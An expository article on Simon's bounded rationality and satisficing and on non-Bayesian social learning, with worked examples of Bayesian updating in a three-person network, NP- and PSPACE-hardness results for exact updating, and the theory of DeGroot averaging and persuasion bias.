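# Bounded rationality and satisficing as models of non-Bayesian social learning

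## What bounded rationality, satisficing and social learning mean

Bounded rationality is reasonable behaviour within the limits of a person's information, time and computing ability. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s while studying how people in firms and public offices make decisions. Its best-known form is satisficing, in which a person searches until an option meets a set standard, then takes it without looking for the best. Social learning is forming beliefs from what others say and do, as when a farmer tries a fertilizer because two neighbours use it.

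Bayes's rule is probability theory's exact method for revising a belief when evidence arrives, and in principle a person can apply it to a neighbour's opinion as well as to a measurement. But the neighbour's opinion may rest on other people's opinions, some of which may trace back to the listener. Working out how much of the neighbour's opinion is new information can take more calculation than anyone does in conversation. Researchers have therefore proposed simpler rules that people may follow, and they call models with such rules non-Bayesian.

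### Simon's case against economic man

Simon set out the core of the argument in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He criticized the "economic man" of traditional economic theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. By Simon's account, economic man needs a list of the available options and their possible outcomes, and must value the outcomes on a scale that ranks any two of them. To maximize expected value, he also needs a probability for each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people can do these computations, or that they do them, in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that living organisms have.

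Psychology in the early 1950s had not worked out how people choose, so Simon openly relied on everyday acquaintance with human behaviour, which he called "casual empiricism". The paper's examples show how a chooser with limited abilities could get by, but they do not test whether people choose that way.

One of Simon's examples is chess. In the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. To find the best move, as economic man would, a player would have to follow every line and value the position at its end. Simon described a procedure that needs far less search. White has in mind a class of clearly won positions, picks a move that might lead to one, and works through Black's replies. If any reply lets Black escape, White drops the move and tries another. If every reply still leads to a clearly won position, White plays the move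 without checking whether another would be better. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

The figure comes from only two positions, and it measures how much work the procedure saves, not how good the chosen moves are. Simon also conceded that the saving depends on the game and is large only if a fair share of the won positions are easy to recognise as won.

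Simon's other main example is a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before the next comes. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. An economist will object that this ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000, but Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. The hard part is deciding where to set the acceptance price.

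An appendix to the paper derives the optimal acceptance price, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and acting optimally from tomorrow. Suppose that one offer comes each day, that it is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that the seller must sell on the last day. The expected price on the last day is $15,000, so the day before, the seller should refuse anything lower. Before that day's offer arrives, the seller can therefore expect $16,000 (the average of $15,000, $15,000 and $18,000), so two days before the end the seller should refuse anything below $16,000.

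The arithmetic is easy for a seller who knows the probability of every offer on every remaining day, but few sellers do. Simon's more realistic seller doesn't calculate probabilities, but starts with a high acceptance price, raises or lowers it in response to the offers that come in, and takes the first offer that meets it.

### Aspiration levels and satisficing

The acceptance price is an example of an aspiration level, the standard that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) credited the idea to Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, who had found that such standards change with experience. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

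Adjusting the standard fixes a weakness in the basic rule. A fixed standard may be so high that no option meets it, so the rule gives no answer, or so low that nearly every option does, so the choice depends on whichever option turns up first. If the standard falls after failure, something will eventually pass, and if it rises after easy success, few options will. Simon also allowed for a person who finds nothing satisfactory to keep the standard and look for options that were not on the original list. He gave students and friends a risky business problem, with a chance of large profit or ruin that nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to stay within the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

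Aspiration levels also let people choose without reducing everything to one scale. Somebody comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work may not know how much extra salary would make up for a worse climate. Under Simon's rule, that person can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three.

Simon's 1955 paper uses neither "bounded rationality" nor "satisficing", though both terms later became associated with it. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the first phrase originally appeared in a book Simon published in 1957. Simon also coined "satisficing", and its usual definition has changed little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes it as going through the options until one meets or exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. Economists have disputed whether this is a distinct way of choosing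 or only optimal search that takes search costs into account. Simon thought people in complicated situations need a threshold because they cannot estimate the cost and benefit of searching further.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) stated his disagreement with economics more precisely by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits a person's goals under the conditions they face, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

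Simon's illustration was the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Once the prices and nutritional limits are fixed, there is one right answer, and an economist can find it knowing only that the shopper wants to save money. A student of procedural rationality asks how the shopper, or a computer, could get to that answer and how much work it would take. For some problems the work is prohibitive. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to compare, and each added city multiplies that number. A theory that prescribes the optimal route is not much help without a workable way to find it. Simon wanted theories of efficient procedures for finding good routes.

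In the same paper, Simon used Bayes's rule as an example of a substantive norm that people fail to meet even in easy conditions. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people's estimates took no account of how reliable the new evidence was, and seemed to ignore what was probable before it arrived. Another psychologist, Ward Edwards, had reviewed many experiments with the opposite result, in which people revised their estimates much less than the rule requires. Simon concluded that people can overreact to evidence or neglect it, depending on the details of the experiment, and he expected at least as much variety outside the laboratory. This variety is a reason for caution about any single formula for how people learn. The experiments also studied people working alone, and learning from others makes the calculation harder.

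### Private evidence and other people's opinions

The economist Xavier Vives, in the textbook chapter *Learning from others and herding* (2009), describes social learning as the way mechanisms other than prices combine what individuals know. Shoppers who buy the most popular brand, tourists who pick the busy restaurant, and readers who buy best-sellers all treat other people's choices as evidence.

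Theorists separate a person's private evidence from evidence that comes from other people. The state is what people want to find out, for example whether a new seed gives a better crop. A signal is a piece of private evidence about the state, and it may mislead. A belief is the probability that a person gives to each possible state. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) explains that social information is often nested, because the people one observes may have acted partly on their own signals and partly on what they had seen others do, and those others may have done the same. Non-Bayesian models mostly assume that people apply Bayes's rule to their own signals but not to what they learn from others. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015) defend this uneven treatment in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*. A person may well know how reliable a private signal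 is, but a neighbour's belief can contain several overlapping pieces of information, and the person may be unable to separate them without knowing the whole network.

### Bayes's rule with two bags

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) showed people two bags in an experiment. One held five yellow balls and two blue, and the other held five blue and two yellow. The researchers picked one bag at random and gave each person a private signal, a ball colour that matched the bag's majority colour with probability 5/7.

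Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two states. It then has a single step:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the first state is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the second state is true)

Before any draw, the odds of the yellow bag against the blue bag are 1:1. The probability of drawing a yellow ball is 5/7 from the yellow bag and 2/7 from the blue one, so a yellow ball multiplies the odds by 5/2. This makes them 5:2, a probability of 5/7, or about 71%, for the yellow bag. A blue ball multiplies the odds by 2/5. After two yellow balls, the odds are 25:4, a probability of 25/29, or about 86%.

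Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so they are zero when the two bags are equally likely. Each yellow ball adds 0.92 (the natural logarithm of 5/2) to the log-odds and each blue ball subtracts 0.92, so a yellow ball and a blue ball cancel out. If the draws are independent, meaning that they do not influence one another, their contributions can be added in any order.

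### Three people in a line

Now three people, A, B and C, stand in a line. A and C each see only B, and B sees both. In this field, a person's neighbours are the people whose beliefs or choices they can observe, so B is a neighbour of A and of C, but A and C are not neighbours of each other. Each person draws one ball in private and puts it back. A and B draw yellow, and C draws blue.

If all three could see all three balls, one yellow would cancel the blue, and the remaining yellow would lead everyone to assign a probability of 5/7 to the yellow bag. They can't, so in each round they tell their neighbours exactly how probable they think the yellow bag is. Suppose that all three use Bayes's rule, know that the others do too, and know who talks to whom.

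| Probability of the yellow bag | A (yellow) | B (yellow) | C (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ball only | 5/7 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| After one exchange | 25/29 | 5/7 | 1/2 |
| After two exchanges | 5/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |

In the first exchange, B hears from both A and C, so B knows all three balls and has a belief of 5/7. A hears only about B's yellow ball, which raises A's belief to 25/29. C also hears only about B's yellow ball, which cancels C's own blue one and leaves C's belief at one half.

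In the second exchange B reports 5/7 again. A knows that B has by now learned of A's yellow ball, which alone would have raised B's estimate to 25/29. Since B has stayed at 5/7, one blue ball must have offset A's yellow, and C is the only other person B can hear. A therefore concludes that C drew blue and comes down to 5/7. By the same reasoning, C concludes that A drew yellow and goes up to 5/7.

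Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, proved a general version of this for people whose signals are numbers that follow a bell curve around the truth. In any network without loops, Bayesians who share their exact estimates reach the pooled answer after as many exchanges as there are steps between the two most distant members, which is two for the line of three. They also found that, from the second exchange on, a member with only one neighbour can copy the estimate the neighbour has just reported, as A and C do here when they move to B's 5/7. The proof also works for the balls because log-odds add.

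The result depends on all of the example's assumptions. If A did not know that C existed, A could not explain B's unchanged report. People must also state their beliefs exactly. In the experiment by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, people announced only their best guess, yellow or blue. C could still infer A's draw from B's second announcement, "yellow", because the balls of B and C cancel and A's ball decides B's guess. A would learn nothing from it, because B would say "yellow" whatever C had drawn, so A's belief would stay at 25/29 permanently. Even exact reports are not always enough. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two Bayesians who start from the same prior belief and keep telling each other their revised beliefs will end in agreement, but the belief they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their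 evidence directly.

Suppose that A, already at 25/29, skips the subtraction and treats B's second report as new evidence worth one yellow ball. A's log-odds rise from 1.83 to 2.75, which means odds of 125:8, or 94% for the yellow bag. That sum counts A's ball twice, B's ball twice and C's ball once, so A has been persuaded partly by A's own opinion coming back from B. Treating one piece of evidence as two because it was heard twice or by two routes is called double counting.

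### Rules for stopping and rules for combining

Simon's vocabulary entered the study of social learning through work on double counting. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003), DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel described their model as boundedly rational because the people in it fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. They built on the averaging rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Under this rule, people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' last beliefs. According to Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz's survey *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), DeGroot applied standard results on Markov processes (chance processes in which the next step depends only on the present position) to a social setting. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) calls DeGroot's proposal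 an ad hoc heuristic for which later papers supplied behavioural foundations.

Molavi and colleagues provided such a foundation for a different rule, multiplicative pooling, in which a person's new belief is proportional to the product of their own and their neighbours' beliefs, each raised to the power of a weight. They assume imperfect recall, meaning that people treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of everything those neighbours have said before. Molavi and colleagues present this as a form of bounded rationality, and it fits Simon's general idea well enough, since limited minds avoid work like keeping track of who told what to whom.

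Satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching, whereas averaging and multiplying are rules for combining beliefs and involve no search or aspiration level. Simon proposed the stopping rule, and later writers justified the combining rules by his broader idea of bounded rationality. Simon is partly responsible for the confusion between them, because he wrote in his Nobel lecture that decision-makers can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory answer in a realistic model of the world or by finding the best answer in a simplified one. Averaging could count as the second kind, since some theorists justify it as a calculation that is correct for one round of reports and that people naively keep repeating. But on so broad a definition almost any shortcut counts as satisficing, and an experimenter would not know what behaviour to look for. The narrower definition, search that ends when an option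 clears a threshold, predicts that people will leave further options or evidence unexamined once they have something good enough.

A person can follow one kind of rule without the other. Suppose A reasons by Bayes's rule but accepts any belief that gives one of the bags a probability of at least 80%. After the first exchange A gives the yellow bag 25/29, stops listening and never hears the report that would have revealed C's blue ball. A's reasoning is correct at every step, but A ends up surer of the yellow bag than the three balls together warrant. The A who double counts listens to every report but combines them wrongly, and reaches 94%.

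## Proofs about the cost of exact Bayesian updating

Exact Bayesian updating took a few fractions and one subtraction in the line of three people. Theorists who model non-Bayesian learning assume that in a larger network the calculations soon become too hard for anyone. They relied on this assumption for years without a proof, and the proofs that now exist support a narrower claim.

### What a Bayesian has to do

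According to Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, a Bayesian in a network must keep the whole history of every neighbour's reports, trace the source of each piece of information in them, and extract only what is new. In the line, A had to do all three to work out C's ball from B's second report.

An agent whose neighbours share a source has to do more than subtract one report from the next. Suppose that D listens to E and F, E listens to G and H, and F listens to H and K. Everyone draws one ball and reports exact probabilities. By comparing E's first two reports, D learns the combined evidence from G's and H's balls, and likewise for H and K from F's reports. If each pair cancels out, either G and K drew yellow and H drew blue, or G and K drew blue and H drew yellow. The three balls favour the yellow bag in the first case and the blue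 bag in the second, and D can't tell which case holds. D has to list the combinations that fit the reports and weigh each by its probability. Here the two combinations balance, so D learns nothing from the three balls.

Kanoria and Tamuz (2011), in *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees*, describe this as a general method in which an agent lists every combination of private signals the others might hold, then crosses out those that don't fit what the neighbours have announced. In the line, A starts with four combinations for the balls of B and C. B's first report removes the two in which B drew blue. For the other two, A works out what B would report next, which is 94% if C drew yellow and 5/7 if C drew blue. B reports 5/7, which leaves only the combination in which B drew yellow and C drew blue.

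The list of combinations doubles with each additional person, so someone in a group of 31 starts with more than a billion. For each combination, that person must also work out what everyone else would have concluded, and those people have lists of their own.

### The hardness theorems

A slow method does not prove that no fast one exists. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) studied whether a fast method exists for groups in which each person receives one private signal and then, in each round, tells their neighbours which of two states seems more likely. Everyone knows the network, how reliable each signal is, and that the others are Bayesians. The problem is to compute a person's correct next announcement from their own signal and all their neighbours' past announcements.

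The first two announcements are easy to compute. People first announce what their own signal suggests, then add their neighbours' log-odds to their own. From the third on, the neighbours' announcements may depend on one another, and Hązła and colleagues proved that computing the third announcement is NP-hard.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, even if finding a solution may be slow. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, and the theorem depends on that belief being correct.

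The proof starts from an NP-hard puzzle and builds a network in which the Bayesian answer reveals the puzzle's answer. The puzzle is like placing cameras on a town's street corners so that every street has a camera on at least one end. It is NP-hard to tell towns that need cameras on at most 85% of their corners from towns that need them on at least 99.9%.

The network has one person for each corner and one for each street. A corner person draws the signal 1 with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0, and announces what they drew. A street person has no signal and listens to the people at the street's two ends. If one of them announces 1 and the other 0, the chance of that pair is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in state 1 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in state 0, so the street person announces 1. A street person who announces 1 therefore reveals that at least one end drew a 1.

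Now an observer listens only to the street people, and all of them announce 1. The corners that drew a 1 must then cover every street, as the cameras would. The more corners drew a 1, the stronger the evidence for state 1, but the observer can't see how many did.

In a town of four streets around one square block, seven of the sixteen possible combinations of corner signals cover every street. Weighing these seven by their probabilities gives state 1 a probability of 63%. An observer who treated the four announcements as independent would get 71%, because each corner's signal arrives by two routes and would be counted twice.

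In a large town that needs cameras on nearly every corner, the observer can infer that nearly every corner drew a 1. If a much smaller set of corners is enough, it is much more likely that some smaller set drew the 1s, so the evidence for state 1 is weaker. The proof adds one more person, whose announcement favours state 0 strongly enough to outweigh the weaker evidence but not the stronger. As towns grow, the observer's correct belief approaches certainty of state 1 where nearly all corners are needed, and of state 0 where a small set is enough. Anyone who could quickly compute the observer's announcement could therefore quickly tell the two kinds of town apart.

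Rounding does not help either, because a person who cannot solve the puzzle cannot tell whether the correct belief is close to 0 or close to 1. Hązła and colleagues used a different puzzle to prove the same for people who report exact probabilities.

A year later, in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, the same four researchers (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result for yes-or-no announcements. They showed that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe makes it harder still. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. The proof builds this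 game turn by turn, each time having a further observer learn from people who already face a hard problem. That observer ends up nearly certain of one state or the other, depending on which player can force the win.

### Rare cases and small groups

Both papers are about the worst case. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that their proof uses particular networks and relies on combinations of signals that almost never occur. For example, if a town has 100 corners and needs cameras on 99 of them, the chance that enough corner people draw a 1 is below one in 10^37. They left open whether the problem is hard in cases that people are at all likely to meet.

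The theorems also describe how the computation grows with the size of the problem. With 1,000 corners, the proof's formula guarantees the observer odds of only about 5 to 4, and guaranteeing near-certainty takes roughly 100,000 corners. Exact updating could be hard in a village or an office for other reasons, but this proof does not show that it is.

Bayesian updating can take too long to compute even in small groups if the model allows for mistakes. A Bayesian may assume that nobody makes mistakes, but real people do, so the Bayesian may hear an announcement that should have been impossible. Bayes's rule then gives no answer. One remedy is quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people sometimes choose wrongly and everyone allows for it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues roughly estimated that a case that takes 4.5 hours to compute with three people would take about 377 million years with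 the seven in their laboratory networks. They gave up on the model and analysed people's choices only up to the first "impossible" event.

The estimate is for one method of solving the whole model, and a faster one may exist. A participant who only has to decide what to announce next also has less to compute than a researcher who must solve for everyone. Still, the estimate is evidence against the idea that Bayesians who allow for each other's errors can easily handle a group of seven.

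### Where exact updating is easy

Exact Bayesian updating stays manageable for groups of any size when signals are numbers that follow a bell curve around the truth and people report their estimates. Every estimate is then a weighted average of the original signals. Shared sources change only the weights, which depend on the network alone, so people can calculate them before anyone speaks. Mossel and colleagues showed that this takes only simple linear algebra, with tables no larger than the group. On any connected network, the estimates reach the average of all signals within 2 × N × D exchanges, where N is the number of people and D is the number of steps between the two most distant. For 100 people at most six steps apart, that is at most 1,200 exchanges.

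Other cases are easy because of the network's shape. Hązła and colleagues call a network transparent if each person's log-odds in every round are the sum of the log-odds of all signals that could have reached them by then. The line of three is transparent, but the network in which E and F both hear H is not. They also found a quick method for yes-or-no announcements on networks where each person directly observes everyone who influences the people they observe, as in a queue where each person sees everyone ahead. Molavi and colleagues describe networks on which Bayesian updating is a weighted sum of log-odds.

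Kanoria and Tamuz studied yes-or-no votes on tree-like networks, which have few or no loops. Listing the combinations takes roughly 2 to the power (d − 1)^t steps, where d is the largest number of neighbours anyone has and t is the round. Their method reduces the exponent to a multiple of td. With five neighbours and five rounds, ignoring constant factors, the exponent falls from about 1,000 to 25. Kanoria and Tamuz concluded that Bayesian learning is efficient in a wide range of situations, "contrary to widely held beliefs".

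Their method lets a computer do the calculation quickly, but this doesn't show that a person could. Most of these results also assume that people know the whole network. Kanoria and Tamuz assume only that people know their own neighbourhood and the random process that produced the rest, but few people know even that about their acquaintances.

### Aaronson on the cost of agreement

A more general case for optimism starts from a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two Bayesians have the same prior belief and their current opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal. The exchange of revised beliefs that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied leads them to agree, but Aumann's theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

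Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves an upper limit on how many messages two people need for their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit is of the order of 1/(δε²), however much each of them knows. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, it is about 1,000 messages, multiplied by some constant. Each message can be as short as two bits. For N people on a network of diameter d, the limit is multiplied by Nd².

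Aaronson then asked how much computation the two people need. Exact Bayesian reasoning fails at what he calls a "knife-edge", where a tiny error in an estimate changes the message. He therefore has them add random noise to their messages and estimate by sampling from the possibilities they have not yet excluded. An onlooker with unlimited computing power could then hardly tell them from true Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the same modest goal of 0.1 and 90%, the exponent is around a billion. Aaronson called the procedure "still not practical", though he expected improvements and concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. The number of messages supports that conclusion better than the amount of computation does.

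His result is compatible with the hardness theorems because it requires less. Its computational part covers only two people and allows them to fail with probability δ, so they can ignore exactly the rare combinations of signals that the hardness proofs use. It also requires only that people agree. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a simple example of why agreement may not be enough. Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, though the two results together would give them the answer.

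### From a hard problem to a simple rule

Even if exact updating is infeasible in most networks, it doesn't follow that people average their neighbours' beliefs or use any other particular rule. Similarly, we can't infer how people play chess just from knowing that it is too hard to solve.

If NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, the theorems imply that any quick replacement for exact Bayesian updating must sometimes choose the wrong state when a perfect Bayesian would be nearly certain of the right one. This applies to both averaging and multiplicative pooling, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

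People might also apply Bayes's rule to only part of their information, or learn by simulation. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that unless one action is best in every state, making the Bayesian choice can be intractable even for one person with a single signal, if that signal is hard to interpret. But someone who can tolerate occasional failure can simulate many cases in which such signals arise and choose the action that worked best in them. This is quick if the number of possible signals is limited, and Liu takes it as an argument for learning from samples. The same kind of premise that others use to defend averaging therefore supports a different rule here. Kanoria and Tamuz complain more generally that any model of bounded rationality involves a somewhat arbitrary choice of heuristic.

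More calculation does not always give a better result, either. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2017), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, studied people who track a quantity that drifts over time, such as a price. In one version, people choose the best possible weights in each round for their new measurement and their neighbours' last estimates. In another, they keep the same weights throughout. In some cases, well-chosen fixed weights give everyone more accurate estimates, because the weights that are best for one person now can make that person's estimate less useful to others later. When everyone sees everyone, learning becomes optimal if people can carry one extra number from round to round.

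### Bayesian crowds can learn slowly

Even when each person makes the best use of what they have seen by applying Bayes's rule, the group may still fail to use most of its information. Suppose people receive a new private signal in every round and see each other's choices but not each other's signals. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) shows that, with normally distributed signals, people learn less in the long run from watching any number of others act than from seeing three other people's signals. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) shows that, with yes-or-no signals that are right 90% of the time, a network of any size learns no faster than ten people who share their signals directly.

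The limit arises because people come to trust popular choices enough to ignore their own signals, and their choices then stop adding information to the crowd. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proved that this limit on speed holds for at least one member of any network, whatever strategies people use, including simple ones. In a large enough network where everyone sees everyone, people can get as close to the limit as one likes with the simple strategy of following their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise copying the most popular choice of the last round.

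Mild errors can improve social learning. In the classic model where people act once each, in sequence, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, measure a crowd's performance by the expected total number of wrong choices, which can be infinite even if everyone is a perfect Bayesian. They cite work by Itai Arieli and colleagues in which people who slightly underrate the quality of others' signals keep that total finite in cases where accurate Bayesians do not. Those people rely a little more on their own evidence, so their successors can learn more from their choices.

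## Theory of averaging neighbours' beliefs

A person using the averaging rule needs only their neighbours' latest beliefs and a fixed set of weights, so they do not have to remember earlier reports or know who else is in the network. Most of the theory is about how much accuracy a group loses by learning this way, and in which networks the loss is small.

### DeGroot's rule step by step

Each person starts with a belief and divides a total weight of 1 among themselves and their neighbours. In every round, everyone simultaneously replaces their belief with the weighted average of their own and their neighbours' beliefs. The weights never change.

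In the line of three, suppose that people give equal weight to everyone they hear, counting themselves. The weights form a matrix, usually called T, with one row for each listener:

| Weight given by | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A and B start with a belief of 5/7 in the yellow bag, and C with 2/7. In the first round, A averages 5/7 with 5/7 and stays at 5/7. B averages 5/7, 5/7 and 2/7 and drops to 4/7, while C rises to 1/2. In each later round, they average the beliefs from the previous round.

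| Belief in the yellow bag | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ball only | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| After one round | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| After two rounds | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| After three rounds | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.565 |
| After four rounds | 0.605 | 0.592 | 0.578 |
| In the long run | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 |

If p(t) is the list of beliefs after t rounds, the rule is p(t) = T p(t−1), so p(t) = Tᵗ p(0). Each row of Tᵗ gives the weights of the initial beliefs in one person's belief after t rounds. A's row of T², for example, is 5/12, 5/12, 1/6. A never hears C directly, but B gave a third of the weight to C in the first round and A gives half to B, so C's initial belief makes up one sixth of A's belief after two rounds. As t grows, all three rows approach 2/7, 3/7, 2/7, so everyone's belief approaches the same weighted average of the initial beliefs.

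### When beliefs converge, and on what

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why averaging usually leads to consensus. In a strongly connected network, beliefs can pass from any person to any other, directly or through others. Someone with the lowest belief therefore has a neighbour with a higher one, someone with the highest has a neighbour with a lower one, and averaging narrows the gap. Two groups that never listen to each other may settle on different beliefs.

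Beliefs can also cycle. Suppose that A and C adopt B's last belief, B adopts the average of theirs, and nobody gives any weight to their own. After one round A and C are at 5/7 and B is at 1/2. After two rounds they have swapped, and they keep swapping for ever. This cannot happen in a strongly connected network that is aperiodic, which means that the lengths of its loops have no common divisor greater than 1. Every loop in the line of A, B and C has an even length. If one person gives some weight to their own current belief, this adds a loop of length 1, which is enough to end the swapping.

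The consensus is a weighted average of the first beliefs, and a person's influence is the weight on their first belief. Let s be the list of influences, and suppose the group runs the rule for one round and then treats the new beliefs as its starting point. It must still reach the same consensus, so s p = s T p for every possible list of beliefs p. This means that s = sT, so s is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. A person's influence is therefore the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives them. A's listeners are A, with weight 1/2, and B, with weight 1/3, so A's influence must be two thirds of B's. The same holds for C, and the three influences add up to 1, so they are 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a related calculation.

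When listening is mutual and everyone divides their attention equally, each person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves. For A, B and C, these numbers are 2, 3 and 2.

The consensus in the line is therefore (2/7 × 5/7) + (3/7 × 5/7) + (2/7 × 2/7) = 29/49, or about 0.592. The group leans towards the right bag, but Bayesians who pooled the three draws would be more confident, at 5/7. An average can never be more extreme than the most extreme belief that went into it, so people who agree don't become more confident, even when their evidence is independent. If all three had drawn yellow, they would have stayed at 71%, although their combined evidence justifies 94%.

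B also has more influence on the group's final belief than A or C simply because B is in the middle. If B had drawn the blue ball and C a yellow one, the group would have settled on 26/49, or 53%, even though the draws would still have been two yellow and one blue. Bayesians would reach 5/7, or 71%, in both cases.

### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo and colleagues gave averaging its best-known defence, which Golub and Jackson set out briefly. Suppose people want to know a number, such as the depth of a well, and each has one independent measurement whose error follows a bell curve. Under Bayes's rule, they should average the measurements, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the error's variance). If A measures 10 metres, B measures 14, and B's measurement is three times as precise, A should move to 13. So if the weights in DeGroot's matrix are shares of precision, the first round of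 averaging gives exactly the Bayesian estimate.

People who average their neighbours' beliefs make a mistake when they use the same weights again in the second round, as though their neighbours had taken new measurements. Suppose A, B and C are in a line, each hears only from the people next to them, and their measurements are equally precise. After one round, B knows the average of all three measurements, so A should copy B. If A instead averages B's estimate equally with their own, which leaves out C's measurement, A's second-round estimate gives 5/12 of the weight to each of A's and B's measurements and only 1/6 to C's.

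DeMarzo and colleagues call this kind of double counting persuasion bias. An early draft, *A Model of Persuasion* by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2000), instead describes people as acting as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information. If A hears only B, A in effect takes B to represent C as well.

A person's influence therefore depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. This may do little harm in a small group that is estimating a number. The best weights for three equally precise measurements are one third each, and weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 make the variance of the group's estimate only 4% larger. The shortfall in the example with the two bags is much bigger because people are averaging probabilities when they should be adding up evidence. B's position doesn't explain it, since with equal influence the group would have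 settled on 4/7, which is even further from 5/7.

DeMarzo and colleagues also concluded that people's opinions on many separate issues come to line up on a single "left-right" spectrum. The line of three shows how this can happen. A and C each give half their weight to themselves and half to B, so the gap between them halves every round, while B gets close to the consensus much sooner. After a few rounds B is in the middle, with A and C about equally far away on opposite sides. This happens for the depth of the well, the bags or any other question on which A and C began with different views. The network, not the subject, determines the order of opinions along the line, although which end is higher can change from one subject to the next.

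Popescu and Vaidya (2019), in *Averaging + Learning in Financial Markets*, call double counting "a strength of the model". Their model has traders who watch each other's quotes and revise their own until they agree on a price. Popescu and Vaidya argue that traders begin with different ideas of whom to trust, and that repeated averaging brings them to agree on how much weight to give each trader. That is reasonable if the right price is whatever the market agrees on, but if there is a fact to find out, people can agree on the wrong weights.

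### When large crowds are accurate

For a group of fixed size, DeMarzo and colleagues found that averaging makes the best use of everyone's information only if the weights satisfy a very exact condition. Golub and Jackson asked whether the resulting loss of accuracy disappears as the group grows. In their model, each person starts with one independent measurement of a true value between 0 and 1. Each measurement contains an error but is right on average. A growing society is "wise" if its members' long-run beliefs get arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of people increases. Golub and Jackson proved that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

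When the whole network reaches one consensus, the variance of that consensus is the sum of each person's squared influence weight times the variance of their measurement. If one person's influence stays above a third, their error alone contributes more than a ninth of their measurement's variance, however many others join. If instead nobody's influence is greater than s, the squared weights add up to at most s, because the weights add up to 1. A measurement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the consensus is at most s/4, which goes to zero as s does.

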